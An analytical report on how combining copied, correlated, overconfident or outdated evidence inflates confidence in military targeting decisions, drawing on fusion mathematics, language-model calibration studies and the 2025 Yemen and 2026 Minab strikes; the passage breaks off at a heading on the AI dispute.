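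Covariance intersection prevents this kind of overconfidence. An estimate's covariance, *P*, describes how large its error is likely to be in each direction. The inverse, *P*⁻¹, measures how much information the estimate contains. To combine independent estimates, software adds their information together. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead:

P⁻¹ (combined) = ω P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹

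The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually chooses the value that makes the combined error smallest. Because the two weights add up to 1, any information that both estimates contain counts only once. The error calculated for the combined estimate is never too small, whatever the correlation. Forsling and colleagues add that when the correlation is completely unknown, no other method can guarantee a tighter limit on the error.

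The guarantee holds only if the error stated for each original estimate is not too small. It also assumes that both estimates are of the same object, so covariance intersection cannot correct the mistake of combining estimates of two different objects.

Covariance intersection is safe because it discards information. If both stations have a typical error of 10 metres in every direction, the combined estimate does too, although ordinary fusion would reduce the error to 7.1 metres if the stations were independent. Covariance intersection does better when the stations have different strengths. If one has a typical error of 5 metres from east to west and 20 metres from north to south, and the other has the reverse, the combined error is 6.9 metres in both directions. Ordinary fusion gives 4.9 metres, and if the stations are independent, that figure is correct and covariance intersection has discarded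 half the information.

*State Estimation* (2026) calls such results pessimistic, because the method treats all the data as fully correlated. Engineers can recover some of the loss if they know more about where the errors come from. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that separates each station's error into two parts. It applies the cautious rule to the part that may be shared, and ordinary fusion to the part that comes from the station's own new measurements. This requires a record of where each piece of information came from.

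Covariance intersection applies to positions and other measurements. The nearest equivalent for the posts about the compound is to average the logarithms of their likelihood ratios, again with weights that add up to 1. Five posts, each with a ratio of 4, then count as one post, and the probability is 17%. This is correct if the posts all copy one report, but much too low if they come from five separate witnesses.

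### Finding the copies

To count origins, an analyst first has to find the copies. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how common copies are in the news, using a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. Their software broke the beginning of each article into overlapping runs of five words. It linked two articles from different outlets if at least 60% of the runs found in either article appeared in both.

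The software linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The real share was probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and so left out many copies. Of 150 labelled pairs that the software had linked, 52 carried the same news agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner and 22 were syndicated articles. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices, but removing that text barely changed the overall share. Posts from a war zone may spread quite differently from news articles, so 18.9% is not an estimate of the copying in a target file.

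Text-matching software works well at linking copies of an article unless the wording has changed. Researchers edited 200 articles as a newspaper might, removing the agency credit and cutting the end, and the software linked 92% of them to the originals. They also had three language models each rewrite the same articles while keeping every fact, name and number. The software linked none of the 600 rewrites.

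A different test ignores the wording and checks how many of the names, dates, numbers and quotations in the later article are missing from the earlier one. It caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent articles. But it caught only 17% of the pairs in which two journalists had worked from the same source, such as a press release. Journalists usually add a few names and figures of their own, which makes a dependent article look independent.

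Even a low rate of missed copies can also let a single report satisfy a rule that requires two sources. If the software catches each copy with a probability of 92%, and misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. With 20 copies, the chance is 81%. Each missed copy looks like a new source, so someone spreading a false claim can make it more likely to pass the rule by repeating it. Tracing each post to its origin by hand avoids some of these mistakes but takes time.

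### How language models treat copies

Metales and colleagues then tested whether language models treat copies of a report as confirmation of it. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. Because the people were invented, the models had only the reports as evidence. Some prompts contained one report. Others contained three identical reports from three invented outlets, with or without a note saying that all three were reprints of one news agency story.

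| Share of false claims accepted | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Copies had a large effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4, and the note did not significantly reduce it. The increases for the two Gemini models were small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash had little room to get worse, because it accepted nearly every claim as true after one report.

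Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to do best in this table because, given the note, it rejected every claim, including the true ones. That correction was too strong. Three copies of a report provide no more evidence than one, so the note should have returned the model to about 64%. The model also accepted all 80 false claims when the three reports used different wording. Different wording is some evidence of independence, but a language model can now produce it in seconds.

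The experiment made the models answer true or false, which exaggerates how certain they were. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the false claims after one report, but for only 4% after three copies, as its answers shifted to "true".

Removing the copies before the model sees them worked better than a note. After both copy tests were run on 15,084 real news articles with inserted claims, phi4 was shown one report from each group of linked articles. The share of false claims it accepted fell from 67% to 14% when the copies were rewrites, and to 34% when the rewriter had added invented details. Its acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. The method barely helped against two liars who coordinated without copying each other, with acceptance falling only from 62% to 61%.

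These models date from 2024 and 2025, and two of them are small enough to run on a desktop computer, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current military system. The results still show that a provenance record helps only if the software or person reading it gives it the right weight.

### When counting each source once makes things worse

Shao and colleagues tested the obvious instruction, to count each source once, on newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. In each of 2,976 invented cases, two sources made three reports each about a yes-or-no question, and each report had a 65% chance of being correct. The correlation between reports from the same source was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The prompt gave the models all these numbers, so each case had an exact correct probability. The researchers scored each model by the squared difference between that probability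 and the one it stated.

When errors in reports from the same source were unrelated (a correlation of 0), Opus and Sol came within 0.1 percentage points of the right answer in 743 and 744 of 744 cases, respectively. When told to use only the earliest report from each source, both obeyed in every case, and their average squared error rose by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. The instruction made them ignore two of the three reports from each source, and so four of six independent pieces of evidence.

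Weaker models responded differently. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give agreeing reports too much weight. The instruction increased its squared error by 0.030 when the correlation was 0 and reduced it by 0.030 when the correlation was 1. GPT-6 Luna's squared error fell by 0.014 when the correlation was 0, although the model rarely followed the instruction. Its original answers had stayed too close to the starting probability, and the instruction happened to move them away from it.

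A gentler note explained that a copy or rewording adds nothing, that different reports from one source may still add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This note did almost no harm to any of the four main models, but it helped less than the strict instruction when a model was badly overcounting copies.

No target file will state the correlation between its reports. A follow-up test replaced that number with a description of the dependence in words. When given the number, Opus and Sol had both come within 0.1 percentage points of the exact answer in all 998 of the cases used. Without it, Opus did so in 319 cases and Sol in 435. Some of the misses were probably small, but even very capable models cannot work out a correlation that nobody has measured.

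When the decision is whether to attack, undercounting sources is the safer mistake only for evidence that points towards a military target. Suppose analysts are 80% sure that a building is a weapons store, and five families separately report that they live there. If each report is four times more likely about a home than about a store, together they reduce the probability that the building is a store to 0.4%. A rule that counts them as one report because the same charity collected all five would reduce it only to 50%.

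### The Yemen strike of April 2025

Open-source reports that relied on one another preceded a deadly air strike in Yemen, though it is unproven that the attacker used them. In late April 2025, the strike destroyed four homes in Thaqban, on the outskirts of the capital, Sana'a. The United States was then bombing the Houthis, the armed group that controls the city. Airwars puts the strike at about 8 p.m. on 27 April and counts at least 11 civilians killed, eight of them children. Drop Site News' *Pentagon May Have Drawn on Anonymous Social Media Accounts* dates it to 28 April and reports eight civilians killed, which was also the first toll given by the Houthi-run television channel Al-Masirah. Airwars also recorded a social media claim that ten Houthis died in the area. Every source it found that named an attacker blamed the United States.

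Two amateur accounts had posted about the area weeks earlier. On 1 April, an activist hostile to the Houthis wrote that it contained a missile launch pad. Early that month, an account that analyses commercial satellite images identified a quarry as an underground Houthi base. According to Drop Site News, the account relied partly on the activist's claim. After the strike, the account's owner apologised for "a very severe mistake" and said their own records had marked the quarry only as "possible".

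The second post combined a fresh look at satellite images with the first account's claim, so it was neither a copy of the first post nor independent of it. With prior odds of 1 to 20, as for the compound, and a likelihood ratio of 4 for each post, the probability would be 44% if the posts were independent and 17% if one copied the other. It would be 24% if their correlation were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration.

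Dropping the word "possible" was a separate error. An account that posts only when it is nearly sure will seldom flag an ordinary quarry. If it also posts guesses as facts, more of its claims will be false, and each should be given a lower likelihood ratio. At a ratio of 1.5, one post would raise the probability from 4.8% to 7%. A reader who saw only the public post could not have known to use the lower ratio.

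CENTCOM denies that it chose the target from such posts. An unnamed defence official told 404 Media that the military does not use information from open-source social media accounts to select targets, but declined to say whether the United States had carried out the strike (*U.S. Denies Picking Bombing Targets From Random Twitter Accounts*). CENTCOM declined to comment on the strike to The Guardian, but said it was looking into claims of civilian casualties from US strikes in Yemen (*‘Nothing left to bomb’*, 2025).

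The evidence against the denial is circumstantial. Drop Site News reports that the strike appeared to hit the coordinates the accounts had posted, and that a counterterrorism centre at the US military academy had cited the satellite-image account approvingly in 2024. The outlet accepts that the match could be a coincidence. Airwars located the four homes precisely but did not say whether they stood at the posted coordinates. A match could also have arisen if military analysts looking at similar satellite images mistook the same quarry for a base without reading the posts. There is no public evidence that AI or any other software fed the posts into a target file.

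News reports of the suspicion aren't independent of one another either. The Guardian takes its account of the posts from Airwars, which cites the news site Middle East Eye and a social media post. These outlets could be counted as several sources for the claim that US forces used the posts, but none reports having seen the target file or spoken to anyone who had.

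## Why fused confidence exceeds accuracy

A fused judgement can be overconfident even when every report is about the right building and has its own origin. The error may be in the inputs or in how an analyst or a program combines them.

Suppose posts about the walled compound have a likelihood ratio of 2, but analysts believe it is 4. After one post, they will put the probability of a weapons store at 17% when it should be 9%. After four independent posts, they will put it at 93% when it should be 44%. The gap grows from about 8 percentage points to nearly 50 even though they multiply correctly, and only better knowledge of the posts would close it. Counting five copies of one post as five witnesses is a different error, made when combining the evidence, and better knowledge of a single post would not fix it.

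### Dempster's rule and the two doctors

Some methods of combining opinions discard disagreement. The best-known is Dempster's rule, part of a theory of evidence that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Each source has a total belief of 100%, called mass, which is divided among the possible answers. Mass can also go to a group of answers, such as "meningitis or concussion", or to the whole list, which means "don't know".

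To combine two sources, the rule multiplies each mass from one by each mass from the other. Each product goes to whatever the two answers have in common. If they have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict, *K*. The rule throws the conflict away and scales up the rest to 100%:

combined mass of an answer = sum of the products that support it / (1 − K)

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticised the rule in 1979 with an example about two doctors. In the version Dezert, Tchamova and Han give in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, one doctor assigns 90% to meningitis, the other assigns 90% to concussion, and both assign the remaining 10% to a brain tumour.

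| | Second doctor: concussion (90%) | Second doctor: tumour (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: meningitis (90%) | Conflict, 81% | Conflict, 9% |
| First doctor: tumour (10%) | Conflict, 9% | Tumour, 1% |

The conflict adds up to 99%. The remaining 1% all supports a tumour, and dividing 1% by 1% gives 100%, so the combined result is that the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors thought unlikely. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) works through a version in which each doctor gives the tumour only 1%. The conflict rises to 99.99%, and the combined result is still 100% for a tumour.

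The same thing could happen with the compound. Suppose one analyst gives a 90% probability that it is a bakery, another gives a 90% probability that it is a school, and each gives the remaining 10% to a weapons store. Both think the building is probably civilian, but combining their estimates with the rule gives a 100% probability that it is a weapons store.

Defenders of the rule blame the way Zadeh set up the example. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, which builds on a 2005 paper by R. Haenni, points out that the first doctor gave concussion no mass and the second gave meningitis none, so each had in effect ruled out the other's diagnosis. If both were right to do so, only a tumour is left. The zeros matter, because if each doctor moves one percentage point from the favoured diagnosis to the other doctor's, Dempster's rule gives the tumour 36%. If the model assumes that at least one doctor is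 right, rather than both, the version with 99% and 1% gives about 49.5% each to meningitis and concussion, and 1% to a tumour.

*DSmT*, a paper proposing a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left Zadeh's unsolved. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts that users should check the level of conflict, but argues that they have no theory for judging beforehand whether to trust the result. Dezert and colleagues designed an electrical circuit in which two branches, set to the doctors' percentages, power three lamps. With both branches on, the lamps for meningitis and concussion each drew 45% of the current and the lamp for a tumour drew 10%. They conclude that the rule disagrees with nature. The circuit is weak evidence because currents add together, so it was bound to produce an average and cannot show how evidence should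 be combined.

The defenders seem to be right about the cause, but this would not help a reviewer who sees only the final 100%. Displaying *K* beside the result would expose Zadeh's case, but not always a second problem that Dezert and colleagues describe. In a version of this problem for the compound, one analyst gives 70% to a weapons store and 30% to "some military use". Another gives 70% to a bakery, 20% to "some military use" and 10% to "don't know". The rule returns the first analyst's figures unchanged, with nothing for the bakery. It would do the same if the second analyst gave the bakery only 10%, and the conflict *K* would then be only 10%. Because the first analyst left no mass for civilian use, no evidence short of certainty can restore any.

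The usual remedy is to discount each source for unreliability before combining, as *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) describes. The analyst multiplies a source's masses by its reliability and moves the remainder to "don't know". Martin (2010), in *Theory of belief functions*, sets out the formula alongside an example about whether a suspect vehicle is near a building. Applied to Zadeh's doctors, it gives:

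| Reliability of each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 30% | 30% | 40% | under 1% |
| 90% | 41% | 41% | 13% | 5% |

Allowing a 1% doubt about each doctor removes most of the false certainty. Treating each of the two analysts as 90% reliable raises the bakery's share from zero to about 15%. But someone has to choose the reliability, and lowering it from 99% to 90% cuts the tumour's share by two thirds.

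US intelligence agencies have used Dempster's rule. Shafer, in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, writes that federal agencies widely adopted a program that used the rule, with discounting, to combine analysts' judgements. This does not show that current targeting software uses the rule. Shafer also says that the rule requires "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", so discounting each source for unreliability does not make it safe to combine copied reports.

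### Software outside its training conditions

A program that is well calibrated on the images its developers tested can be badly overconfident on others. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that in 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this data but was 90% confident. He blamed the training data.

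Image classifiers can report more confidence than their accuracy justifies, partly because they often calculate confidence by comparing only the categories they know. In a common design, the classifier scores each category, and only the differences between scores affect the confidence. With two categories, scores of 12.2 and 10 give 90% confidence in the first, and so do scores of 2.2 and 0. An image that fits both categories poorly can therefore produce the same confidence as one that fits the first category well.

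Even correct fusion carries this input error into the result. Simpson's figures can be read to mean that a quarter of the program's missile detections were correct. If an analyst starts from the stated 90% and adds an independent post with a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability of a missile rises to 97%. If the analyst starts from 25%, the same post raises it to only 57%.

The test is old, and the evidence for it is one officer's spoken summary, which didn't include the number of images or a breakdown of the mistakes. The test is therefore a poor guide to how accurate military software is now. Suitable data may still be hard to collect. Defense One notes that developers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians from more angles, whereas pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get.

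### Agreement between AI models

Checking one model's answer against a second model's helps less when the two make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

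Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, so buying from different companies helps a little. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and designs. Replacing two mediocre models with two better ones therefore reduces the number of mistakes but makes the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing the models' outputs.

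A question such as "Is this a weapons store?" has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. Suppose each model is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%, so when they agree they are right 84% of the time. If they tend to fail on the same cases, both might be right in 60% and both wrong in 20%. Agreement then means they are right 75% of the time, only slightly better than one model alone. (These figures average over "yes" and "no" answers. Where true targets are rare, two models agreeing on "yes" would be wrong more often.)

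Asking one model the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people from a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the full-size model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, its most common answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but was right slightly more often, 52% of the time compared with 48% for the full-size model.

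GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and the questions were chosen to be hard, so 48% is not an error rate for current systems. An exploratory check on three newer Claude models found similar overconfidence in the strongest one. Answers with more agreement were still more often right for every model and question set, but 80% agreement does not mean an answer has an 80% probability of being right.

Models can also be more likely to accept outside evidence when it repeats their own mistakes. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, first recorded the wrong answer that each of nine models most often gave to an arithmetic problem. They then showed the model either that answer or another wrong number about as far from the truth, presented as coming from a user or a tool. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own usual mistake 65% of the time and the other numbers 6% of the time.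 Two large Llama models accepted their own mistakes 99% of the time and the other numbers 63% to 66% of the time.

It is reasonable to believe plausible claims more readily than implausible ones, but doing so is risky when the source and the model share a bias. If a model tends to mistake guarded buildings for military ones, and the person who wrote a post made the same mistake, the model will rate the post as more credible because of that shared mistake. A reviewer will then see the post and the model's assessment as independent confirmation of each other.

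Kawada and Kellis also found that the models gave their own earlier view too little weight once they received outside evidence. Bayes's rule gives the logarithm of the prior odds a weight of 1, but in the nine models its weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. If models underweighted a base rate to the same degree, prior odds of 1 to 20 and one post with a likelihood ratio of 4 would produce a probability of between 36% and 69%, when the right answer is 17%. This would be an error in fusion, since both inputs are correct.

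Telling a model to check the evidence may not be enough. In one study using logic puzzles, each of the twelve models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers it had rejected when asked to check them separately. These were open models with up to about 70 billion parameters, and the tasks did not involve targeting. Stronger models may do better. In tests by Shao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol combined evidence almost perfectly when the prompt stated all the probabilities.

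### Qualifications that disappear in retelling

Confidence can also grow before fusion, as people or software summarise a report and pass it on. For example, Defense One described the Air Force test, in which a program failed after a change of sensor and viewing angle. In 2026 Military Times, citing Defense One, wrote that the program had scored roughly 25% "in real conditions". Defense One had reported the same figure, but only for that change in the test.

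A qualification such as "possible" is more likely to be lost with each successive summary. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the word, it remains after four summaries 66% of the time. If the chance is 80%, it remains 41% of the time. These rates are only illustrative, but a summariser who cuts words to save space will remove qualifications more often than add them, so the mistakes do not cancel out.

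Fusion compounds the error when reports lose a qualifier. Suppose three independent reports each call the compound a "possible" weapons store, and each deserves a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Together they raise the probability from 4.8% to 14%. If "possible" is dropped from all three reports and an analyst gives each a ratio of 4, the probability rises to 76%. In the Yemen case, the word was gone before anyone else summarised the post.

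Wording also affects how often language models accept a claim. Kawada and Kellis gave nine models the same wrong number in different sentences. All nine accepted it more often when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is", by a median of about 18 percentage points. In eight of the nine models, the acceptance rate for a hedged wording fell between the two. A summary that turns an analyst's belief into an instrument reading could therefore make a model more likely to accept it, even if every fact about the building is unchanged.

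A numerical confidence rating is less likely to be lost than an adverb such as "probably" if the record has a separate field for it. NATO's basic target development has no such field, so an analyst's doubt may remain only as a word in the description.

### When fusion improves calibration

Fusion can avoid overconfidence. Suppose two people independently decide whether to post about each of the 2,100 compounds, 100 of which are weapons stores. With the same error rates as before, both people would post about 16 of the stores and 20 of the other compounds. Bayes's rule gives a compound with two posts a 44% probability of being a store, which matches the actual share of 16 in 36. The fused judgement is as well calibrated as a judgement from one post, and it separates stores from other compounds better.

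Those figures assume that the analyst knows the likelihood ratios and that the posts are independent. Ding tested a case where neither assumption was guaranteed to hold, using three confidence signals from GPT-4.1 mini on 50 science questions. The signals were how often the model repeated its answer, its stated confidence, and the probability it assigned to the answer being true. Each signal alone differed from the actual share of correct answers by an average of 30 to 39 percentage points. Averaging the signals' rankings reduced the average gap to 13 points.

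With 50 questions, some of that improvement could be luck, and some probably comes from the method. Averaging rankings tends to spread the scores around 50%, and this model was right on about half of such questions in the main study. The combination was no better than the best single signal at telling right answers from wrong ones. Scores centred on 50% would be far too high for the compounds, where only one in 21 is a weapons store.

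## Outdated records and evidence that never reaches the decision

Analysts can match every report to the right compound, count the origins correctly and give each one its proper weight, and still be wrong because the compound has changed. A stale record was true when someone made it but no longer is. Missing evidence is information that exists or would be easy to get but isn't in the target file when people decide. The two often occur together, because a record stays stale only while evidence of the change is missing from it.

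### How records age

Suppose four independent posts from ten years ago put the probability of a weapons store at 93%. If 3% of weapons stores pass to civilian use each year, and none change back, then

probability today = probability then × (1 − yearly rate of change)^years = 0.93 × 0.97¹⁰ = 69%

The 3% rate is invented, and real rates depend heavily on the object. A record of a dam's location may stay accurate for a century, while a report of a parked truck can be out of date within an hour.

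Adding more old reports doesn't help much. If a hundred witnesses had seen rockets in the compound ten years ago, it would almost certainly have been a weapons store then, but the probability that it still is one would be only 74%. Reports of the same age share a possible error, as copies of a single report do, because one event since then could make them all outdated.

Even a low rate of change produces outdated entries on a long list. If one site in 1,000 switches to civilian use each year, a list of 1,000 targets with ten-year-old records will include about ten sites that are now civilian.

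### When silence counts as evidence

A reviewer may be reassured that a file mentions no school. How much reassurance this gives depends on the chance that a school would have left a note in the file:

chance of no note = 1 − (chance someone looked × chance they noticed × chance the note reached the file)

If a building was certainly military ten years ago and the same 3% rate of change applies, the probability that it is still military is 74%, before accounting for the lack of any recorded change in its file. This example also assumes that analysts who check the building notice a change of use 90% of the time and never record one that hasn't happened.

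| Did anyone look? | Do notes reach the file? | Chance of no note if the building is now civilian | Probability that it is still military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 10% | 97% |
| Always | Half the time | 55% | 84% |
| One time in five | Always | 82% | 77% |
| Always | Never | 100% | 74% |

In the last row, analysts do everything right, but a reviewer can't infer anything from the absence of new findings in the file, because none would appear there whatever the analysts found. The file could look identical in all four rows. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs to know who last looked, what they looked at and where they recorded the result. The date of the last review isn't enough, because rereading an old file without new images updates the date but adds no evidence.

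The same reasoning applies to a no-strike list, which records protected sites such as hospitals and schools. If nobody has been adding new schools to the list, a building's absence from it is weak evidence that the building is military.

### Databases that copy one another, and the Belgrade embassy

Checking a second database helps only if someone compiled it separately. Suppose each of three databases has a 10% chance of being out of date about a particular building. If separate teams maintain them and make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If two of them copy the third, that chance is 10%, and checking all three is no better than checking one. Copying also makes errors harder to remove, because someone who corrects one database may leave the old entry in the others.

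This kind of failure contributed to the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, which killed three Chinese journalists during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away. In July, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that an officer had estimated the headquarters' position from street numbers on nearby streets, a method unsuited to the purpose. Database checks should have exposed this location error, but the databases that staff consulted still placed the embassy at the site it had left in 1996, although American diplomats had visited the new building.

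Some of the checks were also circular. Reviewers compared the target file's coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had based on the same mistaken estimate, so the two matched. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

### The strike on the school in Minab

A US strike in Iran 27 years later appears to have had similar causes. The Associated Press reconstructed it from video, satellite images and interviews in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, then phoned parents to collect their children early. One father left with his ten-year-old son and heard explosions ten minutes later. Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound that the school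 shared with a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the school collapsed.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles from a US airstrike hit the school and found reasonable grounds to call this a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump said in the summer, "I don't think it was us". Admiral Cooper of CENTCOM later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which cites Bloomberg. Three unnamed sources told CNN that the military's own first assessments had pointed to the United States within a week (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026).

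Most accounts treat the strike as a mistake. The newsletter writer msukhareva, who argues that outdated data caused it, notes that Al Jazeera raised the possibility that it was deliberate. No US official has publicly supported that possibility, and the site's reported history fits a mistake well.

The Pentagon's inquiry could settle much of this, but the public has not seen its findings. A US official told CNN that investigators gave them to CENTCOM in April. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release them (Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to hold the report back until after the elections of 3 November (cited in DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). Hegseth said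 on 20 October that the investigation was continuing and the results would come out in time (RIA Novosti's *Хегсет*, 2026). By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date. The account below of causes inside the US military therefore relies mostly on unnamed officials.

### How many people died

| Who counted | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, same day | at least 108 | not given |
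| Minab's prosecutor, early April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | 157 identified, up to 168 in total | 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Iranian state media, as the Associated Press reports it | 168 | not given |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reports it | 182 | 168 |

Airwars has the best-documented count, based on months of matching names to public evidence. It found that all 123 children were 13 or younger and that 26 of the 34 adults were school staff. The UN mission's figures are identical, but the two counts may not be independent. The prosecutor's total also includes an unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic.

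The figure of 168 seems to have changed meaning as it was repeated. The Associated Press gave it as state media's count of everyone killed, while CNN gave it as the number of children killed, in addition to 14 adults. Other early reports put the total above 170. The prosecutor, Airwars and the UN mission all put the number of children far below 168.

### The public signs of a school

The school building once belonged to the Guard base. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and base as a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a newsletter article openly hostile to the administration, summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg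 investigation that dated the finished walls and entrances to 2017. The investigation also described a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Albergotti adds that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

The public information about the building was mixed. The Associated Press describes the school as one of more than 30 with the same name, for children whose families had close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. An analyst or program that searched for links between the building and the Guard would have found real ones, although none of them would make a school a military target. Playground markings are much better evidence of the building's use, because barracks rarely have them.

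### Why the record stayed wrong

In the Belgrade case, the databases consulted did not contain the correct location, whereas in Minab someone in US intelligence had apparently recorded the correction. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a *Los Angeles Times* report, describes how an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. An unnamed US official also told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that the people developing targets did not know.

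CNN and Bloomberg also reported the note, or a similar finding in a separate tool. The four news organisations relied mostly on anonymous sources, so readers cannot tell whether several groups of officials knew of the note independently or had all read the same draft of the inquiry.

The Decoder reports that the official database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in entries. An automated replacement is years late, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both the old system and its replacement, did not address them directly and referred to the thorough work of its analysts.

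Old images may not be the whole explanation. The *New York Times* reported that the imagery used was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. If that and Bloomberg's dates are right, the images already showed the wall, the entrance and the playground. In that case, either nobody checked them for signs of a school, or nobody updated the record afterwards. The Decoder reported that reviewers looked at the building several times without updating the database.

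Three sources told CNN that the military's platform for developing targets contained repeated alerts to verify outdated intelligence again, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency", The New Arab reports. The sources said this contributed directly to the strike. People can easily come to ignore such alerts. If all 1,000 records on a list are ten years old, an alert triggered by age appears on every one and doesn't help identify the ten sites that are now civilian.

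US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, after an order for an extensive assault in the last days of February, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg. That speed made checking harder, but a basic check of every target need not have taken long. At ten minutes each, comparing 1,000 sites with recent images and public maps would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for 20 trained analysts. Ten minutes is a guess, and it assumes that recent images were available. Finding the analysts may have been difficult. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017. He also said that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

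CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional step that tests the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping vetting before the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon had also lost most of the people whose job was to look for civilians. In 2022 it began a programme to reduce civilian harm, which included plans to map where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm staff fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department, and from ten people to one at CENTCOM. No civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the strike.

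Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian protection centre in 2024, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists. He said people there already knew the lists were out of date. It is not publicly known whether the Minab school was on them.

The cuts removed a chance to catch an error that already existed. The record was wrong by 2019 at the latest and stayed wrong throughout the roughly three years the programme existed. A larger staff, particularly a team of ten responsible for the region, might have looked at Minab before the war, but nothing public shows that the site was on anyone's list to check. An unnamed former Pentagon official blamed the cuts more directly, telling the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of them and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

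### The dispute over AI

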